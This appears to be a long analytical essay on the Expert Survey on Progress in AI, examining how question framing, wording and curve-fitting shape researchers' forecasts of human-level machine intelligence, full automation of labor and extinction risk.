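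In the 2024 round, the median for the first extinction question was 10% and the mean 18.3%, Portfolio reports. The median had doubled in a year, which again makes a modest change look large. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%. Opinions still differed widely, with the middle half of the answers between 1% and 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

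Press reports often shorten the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 round all said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise calls the 14.4% "extinction risk". Both descriptions leave out disempowerment, which may be what many respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some written comments suggest the share is low.

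Karger and colleagues got lower figures in 2022 when they asked several groups only about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among experts on AI, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among superforecasters. Their deadline and choice of experts also differed from ESPAI's, so leaving out the word "disempowerment" may account for only part of the gap.

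Other surveyors have adapted ESPAI's wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard that used the first extinction question but added that AI development would be "unimpeded". Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. The added assumption rules out regulation that might prevent a disaster, which should raise the answers. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about this risk, so the poll can't show how much of the difference from ESPAI's results came from the change in wording.

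### Why ask people to assume HLMI?

The main argument for asking respondents to assume that HLMI exists is that it separates disagreement about whether HLMI can be controlled from disagreement about whether it will be built. Without the assumption, a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe could come from someone who trusts engineers to control HLMI or from someone who thinks they will never build it. These two people should want different policies if HLMI turns out to be close. The assumption also lets sceptics contribute what they know. An economist who expects no HLMI for two centuries may still have a good idea of how factories, laboratories and markets would limit the speed of progress once it existed.

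The 2023 results are weak evidence that this works. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. When told to assume HLMI, they gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as respondents who studied in North America. On the extinction questions, which don't include the assumption, their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the North American group. But an 11-year difference in timing could hardly double the overall risk, so part of this gap may be another case of a median jumping between round numbers.

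Few respondents skip these questions. AI Impacts reports that 97% of the 2023 respondents answered the question on the value of HLMI, and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions. It calculates that the median answer on extinction would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least concerned.

These figures don't show that respondents accepted the assumption. Grace and colleagues note that the question on the value of HLMI was the only one in the survey that respondents could not skip, so anyone who found it meaningless had to answer it or abandon the survey. Such a respondent couldn't enter all zeros, because the five probabilities had to add up to 100%. They might have put all 100% on "more or less neutral", reasoning that a machine that never exists has no effect, and this would have lowered the mean for "extremely bad".

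When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts to estimate the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, some replied that too little is known to do so, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. ESPAI's compulsory question does not allow that reply. But the anonymised ESPAI answers are public, so an analyst could check whether people who expect HLMI very late chose "neutral" unusually often.

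## Why does asking for a year give earlier dates than asking for a probability?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast of respondents who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, or about 2040. For respondents who gave probabilities, it took 34 years, or until about 2057. AI Impacts assigned the framings at random, so the difference comes from the format of the question.

### One curve, read in two directions

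The invented respondent's cumulative curve passes through 50% in 2045. She should answer 2045 when asked for the year the chance reaches 50%, and 50% when asked for the chance by 2045. Both answers come from the same point on her curve, so the two framings are equivalent.

This equivalence lets us compare whole groups without fitting curves. Anyone who names 2043 or earlier as the year the probability reaches 50% should also give a probability of at least 50% for 2043. So if 60% of the group asked for a year name 2043 or earlier, about 60% of the group asked for a probability should answer 50% or more for 2043.

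Adamczewski's breakdown of the 2023 answers on when machines could do a retail salesperson's job shows that they fail this check badly. About 85% of the people asked for a year gave 2043 or earlier as their 50% date, but only about half of those asked for a probability put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more. Similarly, more than 85% of the people asked for a year gave a 90% date before 2073, but only about half of those asked for a probability put the chance by 2073 at 90% or more.

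### How large the gap is

The median answers for the two main milestones, also from Adamczewski, show the gap before any processing.

| Milestone | Median answers when asked for a year | Median answers when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

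When asked for a year, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20 years. When asked for a probability, the typical respondent reached those levels at 10 and 40 years. Both times doubled, as did the combined forecast. For FAOL, the 10% dates are proportionally closer, at 40 and 50 years.

The 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the 13 years by which the overall HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. That movement was still real because, as Grace and colleagues point out, even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years for both framings combined.

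The next table compares the surveys.

| Survey | Time until HLMI when asked for a year, compared with when asked for a probability |
|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | About 29% shorter |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | About 43% shorter (published as 57%) |
| ESPAI 2022 | Shorter, but amount not established |
| ESPAI 2023 | 50% shorter |
| ESPAI 2024 | Not established |

The 2016 figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of several factors at once. Grace and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% date. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34, and since e^−0.34 is about 0.71, that framing made timelines about 29% shorter. Place of study had a much larger effect, as people who had studied in North America gave timelines nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia. The framing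 effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the difference between the framings appeared in every forecasting question in the survey and in the pilot studies.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019 with a different definition of human-level machine intelligence, under which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. *Forecasting AI Progress* says the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter, but this seems to be a mistake. The coefficient of −0.570 again applies to the logarithm of the timeline, and e^−0.570 is about 0.57, so timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

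Zhang and colleagues also describe framing as the only significant predictor in the model that combined demographic and survey features, but their table marks an undergraduate degree from Asia as significant too, at the weaker 5% level. They ask anyone citing these results to mention that none would remain significant after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when a model tests many predictors, because some will look significant by chance. Framing narrowly misses that standard, since its p-value works out to about 0.004 and the correction requires about 0.003 with sixteen predictors. The correction also matters least for framing, because the 2016 survey had already found the effect and the surveyors had assigned the framings at random.

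The framing can even affect whether experts appear to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues compared the 2019 answers of 49 recontacted experts with their 2016 answers to questions in the same framing. Those who gave probabilities had significantly later forecasts in 2019 (p = 0.03), while those who named years showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). With so few people in each group, this difference may be chance, but a survey that used only one framing would have supported a different conclusion depending on which one it used.

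### Which years the surveyors offered

Published accounts differ on which years the fixed-years framing used. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds says they were "usually" 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and Adamczewski confirms this from the raw answers. He lists 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL, so "usually" presumably covers FAOL and most of the other milestones.

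Grace and colleagues report that the 2016 survey asked about 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that survey, say its HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40 years, and they used the same intervals for the people they recontacted in 2019. The 25 reported by Grace and colleagues is probably a mistake.

A reader who thinks the last HLMI question asked about 50 years instead of 40 would place the typical respondent's 50% date a decade too late. The choice of years also determines how much of a forecast comes directly from respondents. Since the median answer for 40 years was 50%, up to half of the people in this framing gave a lower figure. Their 50% dates lie beyond the last year on the form, so an analyst had to estimate those dates by fitting a curve to their answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave all the 50% dates themselves.

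Extrapolation barely affects the 34-year figure for HLMI in 2023. The average answer was 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40 years, and a straight line between them reaches 50% after about 35 years. Extrapolation can affect the 2016 and 2019 regressions more, because they use each person's own 50% date. It can affect FAOL even more, because the average answer for 50 years was only 25%, so a 50% date from this framing depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

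### What psychologists have found

Psychologists studied both question formats long before anyone used them for AI. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 round cites two studies as evidence that the formats produce different answers: *Efficiently Encoding and Modeling Subjective Probability Distributions for Quantitative Variables* (2016), by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, and a conference paper by Joe Tidwell, Wallsten and Don Moore. Older experiments show how the answers can differ.

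Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared the two kinds of question in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They asked some participants to name values for stated probabilities, for example a distance that they were 90% sure was greater than the true one. They then showed the median values to other participants and asked for the odds that each was greater than the true value. If the formats were equivalent, the median odds for the 90% values should have been 9 to 1. They were 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75% instead of 90%.

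David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards (1978) compared several formats for asking about 20 quantities, with seven to nine people using each format. When participants named values for probabilities from 1% to 99%, the truth fell outside their range 34% of the time, when it should have done so only 2% of the time. When participants gave probabilities for values chosen by the experimenters, the truth fell outside the range 5% of the time. The chosen values may have helped by giving participants a rough idea of where the truth lay.

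In both experiments, people who named values produced narrower distributions than people who gave probabilities. If the same holds for HLMI, the fixed-years curve should be flatter than the other curve. It should start higher, because respondents give the early years too much probability, and end lower, because they give the late years too little.

### Testing the explanations against the 2023 answers

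Zhang and colleagues write that the cause of the effect has yet to be established. However, the raw 2023 answers are evidence against some of the possible causes.

A tendency to pull probabilities towards the middle of the scale could explain the gap between the two groups' answers at 40 years, but not at 20. It would make the fixed-years curve flatter, as in the experiments. People who named years typically reached 50% after 20 years and 90% after 50, which puts them between 50% and 90% at 40 years, where people who gave probabilities said 50%. At 20 years, however, those who gave probabilities said 30%, and a pull towards the middle can't move an answer from 50% to 30%.

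Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively. The years on a survey form could likewise suggest when a milestone is likely to arrive. That could make the dates later for a milestone that people expect soon, such as the automation of retail sales. For FAOL it should make them earlier, because the last year on the form is only 50 years away, while people who name years typically put the 50% date 70 years away. But the answers of people who saw the form's years implied a later date for FAOL. They gave it only a 10% chance within 50 years, while people who named years gave it a 10% chance within 40.

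Anchoring may still affect the forecasts for narrower tasks. For these, Zhang and colleagues asked about horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years, instead of the 10, 20 and 50 years used in the 2016 survey. The forecasts moved earlier for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the new question required somebody to achieve the task and make it public, a stricter condition than feasibility. Progress in AI since 2016 may fully explain the shift. But among the recontacted respondents, those who named years, and so were shown no horizons, gave later forecasts for the tasks than they had in 2016 (p = 0.041). Some of the apparent optimism in 2019 may therefore have come from the shorter horizons.

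Respondents certainly round their answers, but rounding alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two question formats. The median years for HLMI are 5, 20 and 50, and Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) found that most respondents to a large American survey gave probabilities in multiples of 5 or 10. Rounding makes the medians imprecise, since a typical belief of 18 or 23 years could easily appear as 20. But it should push some answers up and others down, and it can hardly turn 50% into 30%. The combined forecasts, which use everyone's answers rather than just the middle one, also differ by a factor of two.

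Rounding to 50% could matter more, because people sometimes write "50%" to mean that they have no idea (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999). Someone who does this on the 40-year question is recorded as having a 50% date 40 years away. Respondents who name years have no equivalent way to express ignorance. This could explain part of the result at 40 years but not the low answers at 10 and 20.

Some sceptics may also have skipped the question when it asked for years, because they couldn't enter "never", which would make the remaining answers earlier. Other sceptics clearly did answer, though. The mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, which a few enormous replies must have produced. There also seem to be too few sceptics to explain the gap. Removing the lowest 15% of the probability answers for HLMI within 20 years raises the median from 30% to roughly 40%, still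 short of the 50% in the year framing.

Another possible explanation, which fits the HLMI answers at every horizon, is that respondents may start from the present, when HLMI does not exist, and adjust too little. People who name a number of years would start at zero and stop too soon, giving an early date, while people who give a probability would start at 0% and stop too low, which implies a late date. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2009) found that people anchor on "now" when they judge how far away in time an event is. The explanation is more speculative for probabilities, and nobody has tested either part of it on AI researchers.

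Such a test would be fairly easy. After a respondent names three years, the survey could calculate the probabilities they imply for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and ask whether she agrees. Any corrections would show which answer respondents prefer on reflection, though not which is more accurate. ESPAI's respondents now see only one framing, so they have no chance to notice a contradiction.

### One in how many?

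Another change of format had a far larger effect on estimates of existential risk. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X" than when they answered in percentages. Grace and colleagues also report a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for existential risk from AI.

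The "1-in-X" version also included the examples of rare events, so the experiment changed two things at once. The new scale makes tiny probabilities easier to write, while the examples suggest that the researchers expect them. Karger and colleagues' result can't show how much each change contributed.

Critics have used this effect to argue that AI researchers who say "5%" may mean a tiny probability. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that this is unlikely. Someone who believes in a risk of 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all these answers stood for tiny probabilities too. Grace adds that if examples of rare events corrected people's estimates, researchers who had thought hard about the subject should have come across such examples and lowered their figures, but their estimates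 are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and says the smaller answers may be no more reliable than the larger ones.

Her reply is convincing against the idea that 5% is a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, but less so against the possibility that respondents have no settled estimate. The college graduates who answered in percentages also had a median of 5%, and they too could have written 0% or 1%. The format may affect AI researchers much less, because they have more quantitative training and know the subject better. But nobody has yet given them the "1-in-X" version.

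## Why are "all tasks" and "all occupations" expected decades apart?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2047. For every occupation (FAOL), the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. Whether the question asked for years or probabilities changed the HLMI date by 17 years in that round, about a quarter of the gap between tasks and occupations.

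### The gap in four rounds

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The last column is the number of years from the survey to FAOL divided by the number of years from the survey to HLMI.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
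| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

For 2022, AI Impacts originally gave 2059 for HLMI, and Portfolio repeats that figure. The one-year difference hardly matters. AI Impacts warned that it had not yet analysed the FAOL answers, and that an estimate using both questions would probably give a later date.

The gap has narrowed in years since 2022, but in proportion it has grown in every round.

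The raw answers show the gap too, so the curve-fitting did not create it. According to AI Impacts, people in 2016 who named years typically put the 50% date 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. AI Impacts calls this a factor of a thousand, which is correct but makes the difference sound larger than it is. The two medians differ by about ten percentage points, and about half the FAOL answers were 0.01% or less.

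### Why the order is surprising

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and machines that can do every job can do an AI researcher's job. For any year, the probabilities should therefore satisfy:

P(every task) ≤ P(every occupation) ≤ P(AI researcher's occupation)

The 2016 medians for 20 years ahead were 10%, 0.01% and 1%. The 10%, for HLMI, should be the smallest of the three but is by far the largest. This doesn't mean that any respondent gave contradictory answers, because AI Impacts put the HLMI and FAOL questions to different people. The 0.01% and the 1% come from the same group and are in the right order.

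Grace and colleagues make the point more cautiously. They write that one could see an occupation as a complex task, a collection of tasks, or something closely connected with either. On any of these readings, reaching HLMI would mean that FAOL has already arrived or is close. They would therefore expect a small gap at most, and say they don't know what causes the large one. Portfolio reports that the surveyors still found the size of the gap unclear after the 2024 round.

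### How the two questions differ

The questionnaire that AI Impacts used in 2022 shows several differences besides "task" and "occupation".

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions just before it | None | Dates for four named occupations, then for one expected to be among the last |
| Assumption that science continues | Stated | Not stated |
| Machines | "Can accomplish" every task | "Could be built" to do any occupation |
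| Event in the fixed-years version | HLMI "exists" | FAOL "will happen" |
| Last year in the fixed-years version | 40 years ahead | 50 years ahead |

AI Impacts attributes the 40 in the last row to a typing error in the 2016 survey, which the 2022 questionnaire repeats. The error can't explain the gap, which is just as clear at 20 years and among respondents who named the years themselves. The phrase "could be built" can't explain the gap either, since it should make forecasts for FAOL earlier.

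### Does the missing assumption explain it?

A LessWrong page, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, quotes what seems to be an earlier version of the 2023 paper. It suggests that respondents may expect major disruptions to science, which only the FAOL group could take into account in its forecasts.

To explain the gap, the disruptions to science would have to be very likely. In 2023, people who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 55%, on average, and the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 25%. If the two groups differed only in whether they counted disruptions, science would have at most a 45% chance (25 ÷ 55) of continuing long enough. The median answers for 20 years ahead were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, which would lower that chance to about 7%.

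The forecasts for truck drivers suggest that respondents were much less pessimistic about science than this explanation requires. That question also omits the assumption about science, yet in 2016 the median estimate was a 75% chance that machines could do the job within 20 years and a 95% chance within 50. People who expected science to collapse within a few decades would be unlikely to give such a high probability for 50 years. The missing assumption may add some years to the FAOL date, but it is a poor explanation for a difference of seventy years.

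### Thinking about particular jobs

The same passage suggests that thinking through specific examples may have changed the forecasts. Psychologists have studied this as "unpacking", in which spelling out the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Estimates for natural causes averaged 58% when students judged them as a single category, but totaled 73% when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately.

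FAOL can fail to arrive in many ways, because even one occupation that still needs people is enough to prevent it. A respondent who has just considered surgeons, AI researchers and the hardest job she can think of already has several occupations in mind that could do so. She should therefore give "not yet" a higher probability and FAOL a later date, which is consistent with the gap. HLMI also fails to arrive if a single task remains, but the only example in its definition is being accepted on a jury, which respondents are told to ignore.

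The 2016 medians fit this explanation well.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 100 | 0% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

The answers for FAOL are almost the same as those for the occupation named just before it. People who named years put the last occupation 50, 100 and 200 years away for the three probabilities, and FAOL 50, 90 and 200 years away. Grace and colleagues' paper on that round gives the middle figure for FAOL as 100, which makes the two sets identical. Respondents seem to have dated full automation by the hardest job they could think of, as the definition requires, but the HLMI group was not asked to name the hardest task.

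Unpacking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Its effect on natural causes was 15 percentage points, while the average answers for HLMI within 40 years and FAOL within 50 years differ by 30. The choice of examples also matters, since Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples of a category could lower its judged probability instead of raising it. Truck drivers and retail salespeople, by themselves, might have made FAOL look closer to a respondent who expects machines to take over those jobs soon.

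The date respondents gave for automating the job of AI researcher is harder to explain by the search for a hardest job. They gave it before the form asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and it was already ten years later than the other group's date for every task. Perhaps thinking about one concrete job is enough to make people notice difficulties they miss when asked about "every task". Respondents also do this job themselves, so they may know its difficulties unusually well or overestimate them out of pride.

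### What "task" and "labor" bring to mind

In machine learning, a "task" is often something researchers can test with a benchmark, such as translating a text or labelling an image. ESPAI covers 39 narrow tasks, and in the combined 2023 forecasts, 33 of them had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. A respondent who imagines "every task" as a longer list like this might well think HLMI is close. The word "occupation" is more likely to bring to mind a person who deals with customers, notices problems and takes responsibility for a year's work.

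This is plausible but untested. AI Impacts could test it with a method it already uses. According to its FAQ, it tries out its questions on people who say aloud what they think the wording means. A few dozen such interviews about the word "task" would cost little.

The name "full automation of labor" could also suggest that machines have actually replaced workers, not just that they are able to. The questionnaire includes two instructions to disregard adoption, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a research review, still describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents hurrying through a fifteen-minute survey could make the same mistake.

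If respondents added a fixed number of years for adoption, however, the HLMI and FAOL dates should move by the same number of years. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The wait from the survey to each date became about a third shorter, which looks more like a proportional difference than a fixed delay. The FAOL dates are too erratic to settle this, since they moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI date barely moved.

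### Do the milestones really differ?

One could defend the respondents by arguing that a job involves more than its individual tasks. A lawyer also has to decide what to do next, remember what a client said last month and notice when a routine case becomes unusual. A machine might be able to do every item on a list of her duties and still be unable to do her job.

Errors also accumulate. If a day's work consists of 20 steps and a machine gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the day without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Someone who thinks about tasks one at a time could miss this.

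But HLMI has to do *every* task better than human workers, and planning, remembering and noticing are tasks that people do at work. Human workers' mistakes also accumulate, and HLMI must outperform people at long tasks too. The FAOL definition even uses "task" to refer to an occupation, in the phrase "carry out the task better and more cheaply". The defence works only if respondents took "task" to mean a short, separate piece of work, and in that case the wording is still responsible for the gap.

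A better case for a real difference is that FAOL might include jobs that don't exist yet. The questions before it refer to "present-day" and "existing" occupations, but the FAOL definition covers "all occupations". If people keep inventing new jobs, full automation may be a long way off. But the same reading would add the tasks in those jobs to HLMI, so FAOL still shouldn't come later.

### An experiment to separate the causes

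AI Impacts' random assignment shows that the questions cause the gap, but not which of their differences is responsible.

A better experiment would vary three features independently: whether the milestone is tasks or occupations, whether the questions about particular jobs come first, and whether respondents are told that science continues. This would take eight versions of the survey. The 2023 round had 2,488 answers to the two questions, or about 311 per version, which should be enough to detect differences nearly as large as the present gap.

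If the lead-in questions cause the gap, people who think about surgeons and AI researchers before estimating when HLMI will arrive should give much later dates than people who get the usual HLMI question. If the words "task" and "occupation" cause the gap, the dates for the two milestones should remain far apart even when the lead-in and the assumption are the same. The causes could also interact, for example if the job questions change how people understand "occupation" but not "task". A ninth version could test whether people usually overlook the hardest task by asking them to name the task that machines will master last before they estimate a date for HLMI.

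AI Impacts doesn't seem to have run this experiment. Its 2022 questionnaire contains only the two complete sets of questions, and the paper on the 2023 round lists possible explanations without testing them. Keeping the wording fixed makes the rounds comparable, but AI Impacts could give the new versions to a small random group and leave everyone else's questions unchanged.

### Extrapolating from progress so far

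ESPAI also approaches human-level performance without asking for a date. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and what share of the distance to roughly human-level ability the area has covered in that time. If progress continues at the same rate:

years remaining = years worked × (1 − share covered) ÷ share covered

If someone has worked in computer vision for 10 years and thinks the field covered 40% of the distance in that time, the projection is 15 more years. If she thinks it covered only 10%, it is 90 more years, so small differences in a vague judgement change the projection a great deal.

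In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. AI Impacts took the method from the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it gave much later dates than asking directly. The calculation also does not account for acceleration. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half, so many of them might consider their own projection too long.

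The 19-year median is for an easier milestone than HLMI, so it does not clearly support the HLMI date. Each projection covers one research area, and the median describes a typical area. HLMI requires machines to reach human level in every area, including the slowest, and in any work that no area studies, and to do it all more cheaply than people. If areas differ much, HLMI should come long after the typical area reaches human level. The direct HLMI forecast is only five years later, which suggests that respondents to the HLMI question may have been thinking of typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

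### Asking about a percentage of tasks

In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about "human tasks", which they defined as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and avoided the word "every". They stated that jobs consist of such tasks. An AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The machines had to match a typical human but did not have to be cheaper.

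The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents also estimated when AI would reach higher shares, both as a collection of specialised systems and as a single broadly capable system.

| Share of paid tasks | Specialised systems together: years until a 50% chance | One broad system: years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
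| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

Going from 90% to 99% of tasks doubles the expected wait for the specialised systems, from 25 years to 50. Gruetzemacher's respondents evidently expected the last few tasks to be very hard to automate, and the final 1% could take decades more. Yet the 2016 ESPAI respondents who named years gave a median of 40 years for HLMI, which requires all the tasks, ten years less than the figure for 99%. If the last 1% is as hard to automate as the 9% before it, one would expect "all" to take the 90 years given for FAOL.

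The surveys had different respondents, but this probably understates the contrast. More than a quarter of Gruetzemacher's completed replies came from the HLAI conference, whose attendees gave earlier dates than the others. The form had no "never" box. The analysts treated answers above 5,000 years as "never" and excluded them, which removed 15 of the 164 people from both 99% forecasts. Including them would have made those dates later.

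Respondents may treat "every task" as "nearly every task", which would make the HLMI date too early as a forecast of literally every task. Even then, 2116 could still be the wrong date for FAOL, since people can be consistent and still be wrong about the technology.

Percentages are also hard to interpret because people don't agree on how to count tasks. Drafting a contract could be one task or thirty, and a respondent who divides office work into many tasks but counts plumbing as one will get a higher share for AI. The answers for the present, five years ahead and ten years ahead covered the entire possible range, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought they had little value as exact forecasts.

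Later measurements avoid some of this by starting from a fixed list of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI models' work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These figures can't confirm the 2018 forecast that machines could do 40% of all paid tasks by 2023 or 60% by 2028, because they leave out physical work and measure how often an attempt succeeds, not the share of tasks machines can do.

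## How are hundreds of answers turned into one date?

The 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI, 2047, is the year when the average of 1,714 people's probability curves reaches 50%. About half of these people gave probabilities and did not name a year. The FAOL date, 2116, was calculated the same way.

### Fitting a curve to each person

AI Impacts first discards answers it can't use. In 2023 it had 17,793 answers about milestones of all kinds and removed about 1,350 (just under 8%). According to Grace and colleagues, most of the removed answers were incomplete or contained probabilities that fell over time, such as 40% within 10 years but 30% within 20. People who answered that way probably gave a separate chance for each period instead of a cumulative one.

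Respondents type their answers into blank fields, and a few typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2023 AI Impacts replaced these words with 100,000,000 years. In 2022 it had used the latest year that any other respondent gave.

About four people seem to have typed "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI. The mean wait was 457,000 years, almost exactly what four replacements of 100,000,000 would produce among the 875 people in the group that named years. Apparently nobody typed "never" for a 50% chance, since the mean there was only 1,310 years. Four people are less than 0.5% of the group, whereas 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for 90%. ESPAI's milestone is harder, so its share should be higher. The most likely reason it is lower is that people rarely volunteer an answer the form doesn't offer.

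Each remaining answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, which is a flexible family of curves for waiting times that start at zero and may have a long tail of late dates. Its cumulative curve is:

F(t) = 1 ÷ (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total 100%. For each person, the software searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to her three points, meaning those that give the smallest sum of squared gaps between her probabilities and the curve's at the three years.

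A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can usually match two points exactly but not three. The invented respondent from earlier, answering in 2026, gives a 10% chance within 4 years, 50% within 19 and 90% within 64. A gamma curve can come within about two percentage points of all three, which seems good enough.

The curve fits some other respondents' answers less well. Adamczewski shows one respondent who put the 90% date 150 years away, but whose fitted curve reaches 99.98% by then, leaving almost none of the one-in-ten chance she gave to a longer wait. This happens because the measure of closeness counts a move from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than a move from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski estimates that this measure produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. In the worst cases he examined, the curve matched two points and completely missed the third, which was always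 the 10% or the 90% point.

The last step is to average the n individual curves at every year:

Average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

In the 2023 round the average reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL.

### What the method does to disbelief

Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so fitting one to a respondent's answers treats that person as certain that HLMI will arrive, even if they believe it probably never will. Suppose a sceptic gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 15% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve (k ≈ 0.74, θ ≈ 550) is within a percentage point of all three answers. It reaches 50% after about 245 years and 90% after about 1,000, though the sceptic gave no estimate for any date beyond 40 years.

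An answer of "never" may have little effect on the fitted curve. If someone answers 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, the curve matches the first two answers and reaches 90% after about 176 years. Replacing "never" with 100 million or a billion years makes no difference, because the curve is at 100% long before either. This may partly explain why Grace and colleagues found that their results were insensitive to the number they chose to replace "never".

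A better model for sceptics would let the curve level off:

F(t) = p × G(t)

In this formula, *p* is the chance that HLMI ever arrives, and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by time t if it ever does, which rises to 100%. LEAP's pair of questions has the same structure, with "before 2100" in place of "ever".

Three answers provide very little information about *p*. The table gives three versions of the sceptic, using the simplest gamma curve (k = 1) for G, so that F(t) = p × (1 − e^(−t/θ)).

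| Chance that HLMI ever arrives (*p*) | θ | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 100 years | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 5.8% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 19% | None |
| 50% | 105 | 4.5% | 8.7% | 15.8% | 31% | None |
| 100% | 230 | 4.3% | 8.3% | 16.0% | 35% | 159 years away |

Rounded to the nearest 5%, the answers in all three cases are 5%, 10% and 15%, even though one person thinks HLMI has a one-in-five chance of happening and another is sure it will. The early part of a curve that is about to level off looks much like the early part of a slow curve that keeps rising. Adding *p* to the gamma distribution also leaves three unknowns for three answers, so there would be no data left to check the fit.

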